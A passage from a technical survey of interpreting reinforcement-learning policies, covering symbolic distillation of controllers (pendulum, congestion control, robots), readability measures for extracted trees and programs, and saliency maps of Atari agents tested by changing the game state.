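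The averages also hide large differences between episodes. Under explicit Euler at 0.05 seconds, the standard deviation of the Landajuela formula's return is 445, which is consistent with the pendulum settling from some starting points and not others. Between the two methods, returns from identical starts differed by an average of 18 for the network and 577 for the formula.

Explicit Euler makes the task harder because it adds energy that a real pendulum would not have. With a step of 0.05 seconds and the motor off, a small swing around the bottom grows by about 1.9% per step. But this added energy can't fully explain the formula's failure, because the formula also fails in much more accurate simulations.

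### Orbits in which the pendulum never settles

The researchers traced the losses to periodic orbits, motions that repeat forever without the pendulum coming to rest upright. With the Landajuela formula, a pendulum on such an orbit passes the top too fast to stop, falls down the other side and goes round again. In 100 simulations from rest at random angles, the pendulum always settled in the training simulator, but in other simulators some runs ended in endless rotation.

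Cyranka and colleagues proved that such rotations exist for this formula at several step sizes. Multiplying the number of steps in each orbit by the step size gives the time per rotation:

| Step size | Explicit | Semi-implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.66 s | 2.02 s |
| 0.005 s | 1.79 s | 1.99 s |
| 0.0025 s | 1.80 s | 1.90 s |
| 0.001 s | 1.84 s | 1.87 s |

The two methods agree more closely as the steps get smaller. This strongly suggests that the formula would also make an ideal pendulum rotate if it could adjust the torque almost continuously, and that the rotation is not a simulation error. The formula's good score in training depended on the coarse time step. Each step of these orbits adds at least 0.198 to the total loss, which therefore grows without limit.

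The formula retuned with gradients has such orbits even in the training simulator, with each rotation taking 35 to 38 steps. This helps explain why its average return was only −207. The formula has no constant term, so every orbit has a mirror image in the opposite direction. All the orbits listed for the Landajuela formula go counter-clockwise, which is consistent with its constant push of 0.27.

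A longer formula does not necessarily avoid the problem. The researchers retuned formulas of complexity 7, 9, 13, 17 and 19 with both methods and proved that orbits exist for all ten resulting formulas under explicit Euler.

The pendulum can also get stuck without rotating. One of the formulas of complexity 7 is

a = −2.23 ω cos θ − 6.36 sin θ.

In the training simulator, starting at an angle of 2.73 radians and a speed of 0.2, the pendulum had still not settled after 1,000 steps, and its total reward was −7,483. At this angle, about 24 degrees from hanging straight down, gravity contributes 6 to the acceleration. The formula's output exceeds the motor's maximum torque, so the motor pushes at its limit and contributes −6. The two contributions cancel, and the pendulum rocks gently around that point. Finding the cause of this failure by hand would be much harder with a network of several hundred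 neurons.

### How interval arithmetic proves an orbit

A computer rounds at every step, so a simulated orbit that seems to close might miss its starting point slightly and eventually drift away. To rule this out, Cyranka and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, a number between 0.1 and 0.2 times a number between 3 and 4 lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The program rounds the ends of each range outwards.

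The proof of an orbit has four steps:

1. Use CMA-ES to search for starting states that lead to the largest loss.
2. Take a part of the resulting trajectory that almost closes and refine it with Newton's method, which improves an approximate solution of an equation. This gives a list of states x̄.
3. Write the orbit as a system of equations G(x) = 0. Each equation says that one state is exactly what the simulator produces from the state before it. The last state must lead back to the first, apart from a full turn of 2π.
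4. Use interval arithmetic to show that the system has an exact solution close to x̄.

The last step uses the map T(x) = x − A·G(x), where A is an approximate inverse of the matrix of partial derivatives of G. If x is an exact solution, G(x) = 0 and T leaves x unchanged. Let Y be an upper bound on how far T moves x̄, and let Z be a bound on the factor by which T can stretch distances within a radius r* of x̄. If Z < 1 and

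Y / (1 − Z) ≤ r*,

then T pulls all points in that region towards a single fixed point. This point is an exact solution, and it is no farther from x̄ than Y / (1 − Z).

The same method can prove that 2 has a square root near 1.414. With G(x) = x² − 2, A = 1/2.828 and r* = 0.001, Y is about 0.000214 and Z is about 0.0007, so an exact solution lies within about 0.000214 of 1.414. The true distance is 0.0002136. For an orbit, x instead contains every state along the loop.

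Some motions repeat almost perfectly but never return exactly to their starting state after a whole number of steps. For these, the researchers also treated the step size as an unknown and proved that a periodic orbit exists for a nearby step size.

The theorem shows only that an orbit exists; the evidence that the pendulum will end up in it from other starting points comes from the simulations. The researchers argue that their search could find only stable orbits, since a simulated pendulum would leave an unstable one.

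For bad trajectories that are not periodic, the program runs the simulator on a very narrow interval of starting states and shows that the pendulum stays away from upright. The intervals widen with every step, so a proof for 1,000 steps required numbers with 163 binary digits of precision, about three times as many as usual.

### The network's own bad trajectories

Cyranka and colleagues ran the same search on the network and found no stable orbits or especially long failures for the pendulum. The worst trajectory in the training simulator lost 426 over 1,000 steps, while the average was 149 over 200 steps. Under explicit Euler, the worst loss was 401, compared with 5,391 for the Landajuela formula.

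The worst loss for one of their own formulas in the training simulator was 9,870. This equals 1,000 × π², the loss for hanging motionless for the whole run. Every term of the formula contains sin θ or ω, so the torque is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest. This failure is less dangerous than the loss suggests, because the formula amplifies motion near the bottom and a slight push would start the swing. The rotations are more serious because the pendulum can enter them from ordinary starting points.

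The network did worse on a second task, in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. Its average return was still much more consistent than the formula's. It went from 383 in the training simulator to 381 with the other method, while the return of a formula of complexity 21 fell from 334 to 220. But when the researchers halved the step size, allowed the cart to leave the track and added a penalty for speed, the network's worst score under semi-implicit Euler was −396,075, compared with −11,204 for the formula. They also proved that periodic orbits exist under the network's control, in which the pole keeps making small oscillations around upright. They believe this is the first such proof for a deep network controller.

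The researchers suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The ten-neuron network fits this pattern in most of the pendulum tests, with returns between those of the large network and the formulas. Another possible explanation is that retuning adapted a few constants too closely to one simulator. Retuning them for the average return over several step sizes would help tell which explanation is right.

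### What retuning does to an explanation

PySR had already tuned the constants to match the network's actions, so retuning them to raise the return will normally worsen the match on the same states. The original formula describes the network's actions better, although it controls the pendulum poorly. Retuning produces a new controller that works well in the training simulator but was optimised separately from the network and has its own failures.

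The two ways of retuning also produced different formulas. Written in the same form, the CMA-ES version is

a = −2.09 ω cos θ − 8.40 sin θ cos θ + 0.24 sin θ.

The first two terms are close to those of the gradient version, but the last term has the opposite sign. Neither formula therefore shows that the network has a weak general tendency to push towards upright or away from it. The first two terms are more likely to describe the network, because they are similar in both versions. Checking even these would require comparing the formula's torques with the network's, state by state, but the tables in the study compare returns.

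Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) go further in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They train a network to play video games and fit one formula per action, whose inputs are features of objects that a separate network detects on the screen. They then improve the formulas by changing both the constants and the structure, so even the form of a formula may no longer come from the original policy.

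### Rules for internet congestion control

Formulas can also replace neural networks in larger systems. For example, a computer sending data over the internet has to decide how fast to send. Sending too fast makes the network drop packets, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. The decision has to be quick because it happens many times per second inside the operating system.

*Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (Sharan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) starts from Aurora, a neural network trained with PPO to adjust the sending rate. Its inputs describe how delays are changing, how they compare with the shortest delay seen, and how much of the sent data arrives. The reward increases with throughput and decreases with delay and packet loss.

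They recorded the network's decisions once and searched for a tree of formulas that reproduced them. The formulas could include ordinary arithmetic, comparisons and an operation that measures the trend of a signal. The rules could also store a value between decisions to track whether the connection was recovering from congestion.

The resulting tree raises the rate if the delays are stable and nearly all data arrives. If delays start to grow, it raises the rate more slowly. If they keep growing, it lowers the rate and switches to recovery, which it leaves only after the delays have levelled off and then fallen. A network engineer can compare each of these rules with existing methods.

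A single tree did not suit all conditions, so the researchers divided the conditions into four groups by the return Aurora achieved. They trained a new network for each group and distilled it into a tree. During use, a simple classifier picks the tree whose conditions look most like the current ones. The four trees have similar structures and differ mainly in how early and how strongly they react.

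| Controller | Operations per decision | Time per decision (µs) | Average throughput, lossy link (Mbps) | Squared error, changing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1,488 | 864 | 27.55 | 53 |
| Single tree | 48 | 23 | 28.40 | 85 |
| Four trees | 63 | 37 | 28.55 | 44 |

The lossy link had a capacity of 30 Mbps and dropped some packets at random. TCP CUBIC, a standard method that treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion, averaged only 1.27 Mbps. The last column shows how far the sending rate was from ideal when the capacity switched between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds.

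On the changing link, the tree copied from a single network did worse than Aurora. The four trees did better, but they came from four other networks, so they can't explain Aurora.

Sharan and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from using formulas or from distillation in general. They distilled Aurora, which had an average return of 832, into a network half its size, which averaged 641. They then distilled the smaller network into formulas, which averaged 687, better than the network they copied but well below Aurora. The researchers think formulas work well for congestion control because it is largely a matter of rules. If so, formulas may not work as well for every task.

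### Formulas for a four-legged robot

Walking is much harder. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, trained four networks with PPO to make a simulated Unitree A1 robot walk, trot, pace and bound. Each network learned from about 205 hours of simulated experience. For each gait, they collected ten minutes of data for distillation, in 30 episodes of 1,000 steps.

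The copies were trained with a variant of DAgger in which the network and its copy take turns choosing actions. The network chooses every action at first, but only one in eight by the end. Without this gradual change, the copies' gaits were unstable.

They compared PySR's formulas with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and explainable boosting, which adds up one curve per input and some terms for pairs of inputs. Each curve and pair term can be plotted. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's actions that the copy reproduces.

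| Gait | Formulas | Gradient boosting | Explainable boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Trot | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pace | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bound | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On their own, the formulas kept the robot walking for only a couple of gait cycles. The other two models completed the test episodes, and the gradient-boosted model earned over 10% more reward than the original network.

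The formulas did much better when the network chose every second action. Together they scored 12% higher than the network alone for pacing and 10% higher for bounding. Performance fell quickly when the network acted less often than about once every four to six steps, depending on the gait. The network was apparently correcting the formulas' mistakes before the robot fell. A test with such frequent corrections is weak evidence that a surrogate can do the task alone.

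The formulas were not easy to read either. PySR could build formulas with a complexity of up to 90, and Acero and Li left out an analysis of them partly because of their length. They say longer searches might improve the results but would take a lot of time. They also did not retune the constants for return, the step that had turned failure into success for the pendulum. The robot study therefore shows only that fitting a formula to the network's actions was not enough, and it leaves open whether some other formula could make the robot walk.

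### Formulas built around known rules

A formula can be shorter if it only has to describe how the network departs from a rule that people already know. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) takes this approach with a network that reduces the risk of holding stock options. The standard Black–Scholes theory tells a trader how many shares to hold for each option. The study uses symbolic regression to find a correction g to this number:

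shares = Black–Scholes value + g(price relative to the strike, time left, volatility),

limited to between 0 and 1. The correction shows directly where the network differs from the textbook. In trading tests, the formula often kept or increased the network's advantage over Black–Scholes, but it was not better than the network on every measure.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts formulas for controlling mobile phone networks. It fits one formula for each action, such as setting transmitter power, and uses named concepts as inputs instead of raw measurements. The search favors formulas that match the original policy's decisions, so the result is closer to an explanation of that policy than a formula retuned for return would be.

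*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives priority to the task instead. It distils a controller for a Belgian offshore wind farm into a transparent model and tests it on historical data. The original network cut the cost of deviating from the planned power supply by 93%, and the transparent model cut it by 82%. The transparent model still did better than a distilled decision tree or the simple price threshold that the industry often uses.

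### Programs written by language models

Language models can also produce readable controllers, written either as formulas or as programs with conditions, loops and memory. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, to turn the neural policies of simulated creatures into symbolic ones. This is still distillation in the usual sense, because the study evaluates the symbolic policies by how closely they match the original ones.

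In most of the recent work with large language models, the models write controllers directly instead of extracting formulas from trained ones. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), language models wrote and revised controllers for 27 standard tasks, including Pong, LunarLander and several walking robots. The model gets a description of the task and a simple starting program, tests its changes in the simulator and keeps the best version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204. The best programs, written by Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained with PPO.

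The advantage was largest in tasks with discrete actions (0.864 against 0.733) and much smaller in tasks with continuous actions (0.633 against 0.603). The PPO networks were small and trained for at most a million steps per task, so longer training might change the comparison. Writing the programs took 23 hours, and training the PPO networks took about five. Changes to a program's structure succeeded slightly less often than changes to its constants, but usually brought larger gains. Retuning the constants of a fixed formula, as in the pendulum study, misses those gains.

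Other studies take a similar approach. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports Python programs for Atari games that compete with deep reinforcement learning after 52% to 98% less training time. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) examines when such programs can replace standard reinforcement learning. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), coding agents read the environment's source code and turn its rules into a policy.

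*Program Distillation* distills knowledge from a language model rather than from a trained policy network. Like the Landajuela formula, its programs are readable from the start, and someone who needs a new controller may prefer them to a network. But they don't explain what a network already in operation does.

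## Testing whether people can read an extracted policy

A tree or formula explains a policy only to someone who can follow it, but most of the studies described so far counted nodes or parameters and did not test readers. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* discusses a more exact idea, simulatability, which means that a person can take a model's input and work out its output in a reasonable time. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this idea, how hard it is to compute a single action and how hard it is to read the whole policy.

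The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one Mountain Car policy is a full decision tree with ten levels of splits, and another is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and three outputs. The network multiplies and adds, replaces negative results in the hidden layers with zero, and takes the action with the largest output.

| Policy | Work for one action | Whole policy |
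|---|---|---|
| Ten-level tree | 10 comparisons | 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves |
| Small network | 14 multiplications, 14 additions, 6 comparisons | 21 numbers |

The tree is easier to follow for a single action, especially as people compare numbers faster than they multiply them. But to know everything the tree can do, a person has to read about 2,000 splits and leaves, while the network fits on a few lines. A lopsided tree can be harder than the network in both respects. With 128 leaves, it can require up to 127 comparisons for one action, against 34 operations for the network.

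*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* objects to VIPER's larger trees because people cannot do the computations of a very deep tree themselves, even though they can always list the conditions that led to an action.

### Run time and program size as substitutes for readers

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two computer measurements instead. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of computing that action by hand, and the size of the policy's program in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

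They took networks already trained on 16 tasks: eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. For Atari, they used lists of object positions as inputs instead of pixels. They copied the networks into 15 kinds of simpler policy: a linear one, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of tree with slanted splits, and four small networks. Repeated runs with different imitation methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies, only 400 of them for Atari.

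Before measuring the policies, they "unfolded" them into plain Python programs with every operation written out. Without this step, policies of the same kind but very different sizes had almost the same scores, because the measurements mostly reflected the software library that stored them. One of the unfolded programs is a linear policy for Mountain Car. It calculates three scores from the position x and velocity v and picks the action with the highest:

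- left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes the car right. A person can check this in a minute or two.

With unfolded programs, trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by run time, but networks could be more readable than trees of similar size when it was measured by number of bytes. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier user studies as support for their method. Those studies found that people understand trees more easily than equations and that a model's size affects how easily they understand it. But the studies mostly concerned classifiers, and nobody showed the 40,000 policies to people.

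### Large problems, lost return and verification

Kohler and colleagues used the measurements to address three questions. The first was whether readable policies exist for large problems. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong (20 state variables) and HalfCheetah (17), but none solved Seaquest (180). The number of state variables was also the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be. This is partly built into the measurement, because a linear policy multiplies every variable by a weight and so takes longer to run when there are more variables.

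A readable policy for Seaquest may still exist despite this result. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* reports tests of 64-node programs on eight Atari games, including Seaquest. The programs matched their networks in six games and came close in the other two. The method removed variables that never changed, which cut Seaquest's from 172 to 54, and used slanted splits. The two studies also used different standards, as the 2025 study required a fixed score of 2,000 while the earlier one compared each program with its own network.

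The answer to the second question, whether making a policy more readable lowers its return, depended on the task. In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return. The best compromise was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. The more complex copies of the Pong policy failed to solve the game, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. But Pong doesn't require a simple policy, since the original network could play it.

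The third question was whether readable policies are easier to verify. For each task, the researchers generated 500 random queries about whether any state in a given region leads to an action in a given range. A useful query would be whether a lunar lander close to the ground ever pushes itself downwards. Verification time rose exponentially as networks became less readable by either measure. The researchers tested only networks, because trees need different verification software and the times would not have been comparable. The results therefore show that smaller networks are easier to verify, but not how trees compare with networks.

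### Where the measurements mislead

A policy's run time depends partly on the software that runs it. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, trees with 64 splits took an average of 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 microseconds as objects in a standard library. Unfolding removes this difference, but a computer still takes about as long to multiply two decimals as to compare them, while a person takes longer to multiply them.

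A policy can score better on program size while becoming harder to read. Replacing the name "vertical_velocity" with "F13" everywhere saves bytes, but readers can no longer tell from the name what the variable measures.

Neither measurement shows whether a reader grasps the strategy. In the Mountain Car example, someone could compute action after action without noticing a pattern. Subtracting the "left" score from the "right" score shows that the car prefers right to left when

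v > 0.044x + 0.013.

Near the valley floor, the rearranged rule roughly means "push in the direction you are moving". It is only somewhat shorter than the original scores but much easier to understand.

### SILVER and its successors

Two recent studies asked people to work out what an extracted tree would do. Both used methods that developed from SILVER, a method by Li and colleagues for turning a policy into a linear rule. SILVER works as follows:

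1. Record the states that the policy visits and calculate the Shapley value of every feature in each state.
2. Group the resulting lists of Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find points about equally far from the centres of two clusters, and look up the states they came from.
4. Fit a line through these boundary states. The policy takes one action on one side of the line and the other action on the other side.

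For a PPO policy that balances a pole on a cart, SILVER produced the expression

f = −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014,

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle and a dot marks a speed. The cart pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the pole leans or falls to the right, f tends to become negative and the cart moves to the right to catch it. The rule got the maximum return of 500 in ten test episodes.

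Even a rule this short can be unusable if its units are missing. SILVER's rule for a PPO policy in Mountain Car is to push left if v < 0.35x − 0.3. In the standard units, the right-hand side is at most −0.09 and the velocity is at least −0.07, so the car would always push right and never escape the valley. But Li and colleagues found that the rule outperformed the original network, so it presumably applies to rescaled variables. Their rule for the A2C policy has the same problem.

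SILVER assumes two actions and a few meaningful features. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, adapted it to Atari games by labeling each boundary state with the action the network would take there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and they used one boundary state for each pair of actions, so they fitted its surrogates to just 36 states. In RoadRunner, a tree that agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states earned more than the network, while a logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man agreed in 82.9% but performed poorly.

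ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary states and fits the surrogates to every state the network visits in 1,000 episodes. It still calculates Shapley values to describe which features matter, but they no longer affect the surrogates. The surrogates simply learn to imitate the network on those states, without the corrections that DAgger adds.

| Task | Original policy | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
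|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The numbers are percentages of the original policy's return. The table leaves out the A2C policies for the two Atari games because they always took the same action.

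Linear regression fails because it treats an action's number as a quantity. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. When left and right are about equally likely, the regression predicts about 2, which fires the main engine. The very large percentages can also mislead, because a modest difference in points becomes a large percentage when the original policy scored close to zero.

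### Four questions about Ms. Pac-Man

Qian and colleagues' user study had 50 participants and used a single tree, a copy of the PPO policy for Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and Zhao's earlier study had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning. In the comprehension task, participants received the tree and the feature values of four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. In a separate task, participants watched pairs of game clips, played by the original policy or by a surrogate, and rated their trust in each agent's decisions.

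The paper presents the results in charts but does not state average accuracy, time or trust. It concludes that ReShap preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". The comprehension task had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a tree is easier to follow than, for example, a logistic regression.

The questions also do not match the published tree. That tree starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give only features 2, 4 and 12, mostly with values in the thousands. They match the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier study. In question 2, for example, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. These are all below the earlier tree's respective thresholds of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, so the answer is action 7. Participants therefore apparently saw the earlier tree, which was fitted to 36 states, and not the one whose returns appear in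 the table.

Question 2 requires only three comparisons and no knowledge of Ms. Pac-Man. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the tree, but not that they can predict the network's actions. Since the LunarLander tree matched the DQN policy in only 78% of states, even a person who followed it perfectly would predict the wrong action in the other 22%.

### Features without names

A more serious problem with the Ms. Pac-Man tree is that it makes only the last step of the decision readable. Its inputs are 16 numbers that an image-processing network calculates from four game frames. With the standard layer sizes for its design, that network has about 128,000 weights. Nobody watching the game can tell whether feature 13 is above 0.81 without running the network.

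This may also help explain why the trees earned nearly the full return on Atari but not in LunarLander. On Atari, the tree receives 16 features from the policy's own image-processing network, which has already done most of the policy's computation. In LunarLander, the tree starts from physical measurements, which makes it harder to fit but much easier to check. Vertical velocity was the most influential feature for all three LunarLander policies, which makes sense for a craft that has to land softly.

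Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the Atari features have no clear meaning. They asked a language model to put the tree's decisions into plain English, with a reason specific to the game. For one state, the model's explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs, which only repeats the path through the tree. Qian and Zhao note that features numbered above 10 contributed most in Ms. Pac-Man, but these numbers carry no information because the order of a network's outputs is arbitrary and can change each time it is trained.

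One remedy is to replace the 16 features with a list of game objects and their positions, as Kohler and colleagues did, but the list may leave out something important, such as the walls of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man or the oxygen level in Seaquest. Qian and colleagues instead plan to use models trained on images and text to label the features by meaning. These labels would need to be tested by editing the game, as with the labels on the Atari maps.

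Meaningful names do not guarantee a readable rule either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* includes a program copied from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program applies the same amounts, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the variables it relies on make sense. But its first split tests whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. Although both variable names are clear, their difference has no obvious meaning, and the original schedule is much easier to understand.

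### Trust and understanding

A trust rating measures how willing people are to rely on a policy. It can rise because a decision tree looks orderly or the agent plays well in a video clip, even if people cannot predict the agent's next move. Someone who understands a policy well may trust it less because they have seen where it fails.

Qian and colleagues call their clip-rating task "trust calibration", but calibrated trust should be high where a policy works and low where it fails. To measure this, researchers could include situations where the policy fails and show the tree to only half of the participants. If the tree raised trust as much where the policy fails as where it works, it would make people more confident without helping them judge the policy.

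*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* also relied on ratings. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners compared Pong policies from four methods and gave the paper's programs the highest scores for showing which inputs matter, how the policy uses them and whether it acts for the right reasons. The study did not check whether these impressions were correct.

Its editing experiments provide stronger evidence, though the researchers did the editing themselves. The Seaquest program, like the network it was copied from, rarely brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top that sends the submarine up when it has a diver, and the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. To write that line, they had to know what the program was doing wrong and which variable referred to a diver, and the result showed that they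 were right. They corrected only the copy, so the original network still had the fault.

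## Saliency maps of Atari agents, tested by changing the game

A network that plays Atari games from the screen receives thousands of pixels, and its weights do not list the ones it uses the way a readable program lists its variables. Researchers draw saliency maps, which colour each part of a frame by how much the network's output changes when that part changes. Each saliency map covers a single frame, whereas the t-SNE maps showed thousands of states at once. The three main ways to compute a saliency map can mark quite different parts of the same screen.

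### Gradients, blurs and masks

A gradient map shows the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a network that calculates the state value and the advantages separately, so it can draw a map for each:

|∂V(s)/∂sₚ| and |∂A(s, a*)/∂sₚ|,

where sₚ is the brightness of pixel p and a* is the action with the largest advantage. In Enduro, the value map marked the score and the road near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map marked very little while the road was clear, but it marked a car directly in front. (The same derivative with respect to a joint angle or a speed is easier to interpret, because those quantities have a physical meaning.)

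Gradient maps are often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest that this is because a derivative can describe changes that make no visual sense. They blur a small patch of the frame instead:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B.

Here I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at the centre of the patch and fades to zero around it. The saliency of the patch is

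S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(I) − zₐ(I′))²,

where zₐ is the score that the network gives action a before it converts the scores into probabilities. A second map uses the change in the critic's value estimate. The researchers centred a patch on every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 blurs.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour and calculates

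w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a).

They call an object "good" if w is positive and "bad" if it is negative. But w, like the Shapley values of a critic, explains the predicted return and not necessarily the choice of action.

A toy example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose a network's output for "up" is

f = 4 × min(1, b₁ + b₂) + 0.5 g,

where b₁ and b₂ are the brightness of the two pixels that form the ball, and g is the brightness of a background pixel far away. The ball is white (b₁ = b₂ = 1) and the background is black (g = 0), so f = 4. No other output depends on these pixels.

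| Method | Saliency of the ball | Saliency of the background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blur that dims both ball pixels to 0.3 | ½ × (4 − 2.4)² = 1.28 | 0 |
| Mask over the ball | 4 − 0 = 4 | no object to mask |

The gradient at the ball is zero because the ball is more than bright enough for the network to detect, so dimming one pixel slightly makes no difference. Blurring does not change the background pixel because everything around it is also black. The gradient map would therefore mark only the empty background, while the other two would mark only the ball.

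### Early readings of the maps

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to interpret agents trained with A3C. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle and barely marked the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits the game's predictability and had overfitted to this opponent.

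Another possible explanation is that the agent, which has a memory, may have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, since the researchers blurred only the current one. Blurring the ball would then have little effect even though the agent depends on it. Changing the ball's direction in mid-flight would help distinguish the two explanations.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that showed which move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random hints. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as a human baseline, and their play looked the same. In all three games tested, the saliency maps clearly showed that only the agents with useful hints relied on the hints. This is good evidence that blurring can reveal dependence on a fixed, isolated patch of the screen, but weaker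 evidence about moving objects whose meaning depends on their surroundings.

The maps also helped people spot the problem. Of 31 students who watched videos of both agents playing Breakout, 35.5% thought the control agent had the more robust strategy. After they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether object maps help people predict an agent's next move. Forty participants watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important turn. Half then saw three screenshots and half saw three object maps. The groups predicted 56.5% and 58.0% of moves correctly, not a significant difference. In one clip, the agent went down towards some pellets. In the map group, 60% predicted this, while 75% of the screenshot group expected it to turn left for a cherry. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The maps left out the maze walls and did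 not identify the objects, so each group had information the other lacked.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 such claims. They treated the marked areas as the agent's focus in all 46, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only three claims had further experimental support.

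Two of the three are Annasamy and Sycara's tests with an extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and an inverted formation in Space Invaders. The other concerns oxygen in Seaquest. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a method for generating new game screens that provoke a chosen behaviour, instead of marking pixels on an existing screen. According to the claim that Atrey and colleagues quote, screens that maximised an action's Q-value often showed low oxygen, whichever action it was. If the agent had learned to surface for air, these screens should have appeared mainly for "up". When the researchers ran the agent, it died mostly from suffocation.

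Some of the other claims would be hard to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend specifying, for every claim, which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the objects and see whether the prediction holds.

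### Frames that the game could never produce

In normal play, the game's internal state determines the screen, and the screen determines the agent's action. Saliency methods change only the screen, so they can create frames that no state of Breakout produces, such as a blurred ball among sharp bricks or a screen without a paddle. The network never saw such frames in training, so its output may change because the frame is unfamiliar rather than because information about the ball is missing.

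Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. The resulting frame is always valid, but a change can still affect more than the experimenter intended. Moving the player in a maze, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. The researchers therefore looked for changes that preserve the concept being tested. For example, a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout is still a tunnel if all the bricks move sideways.

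They trained agents with A2C, an algorithm closely related to A3C, and ran three experiments. In each, they computed gradient, blur and object maps.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Saliency maps of Breakout agents often strongly highlight a tunnel, and many people take this to mean that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel should stay salient when its position changes.

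The saliency pattern did not move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more salient. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and using mirror images of the scene. The pattern did not move with the tunnel in these tests either.

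Because the marking depended heavily on location, the original map can't be used as evidence that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. The agent may still aim at tunnels in particular places, because the experiment measured only saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

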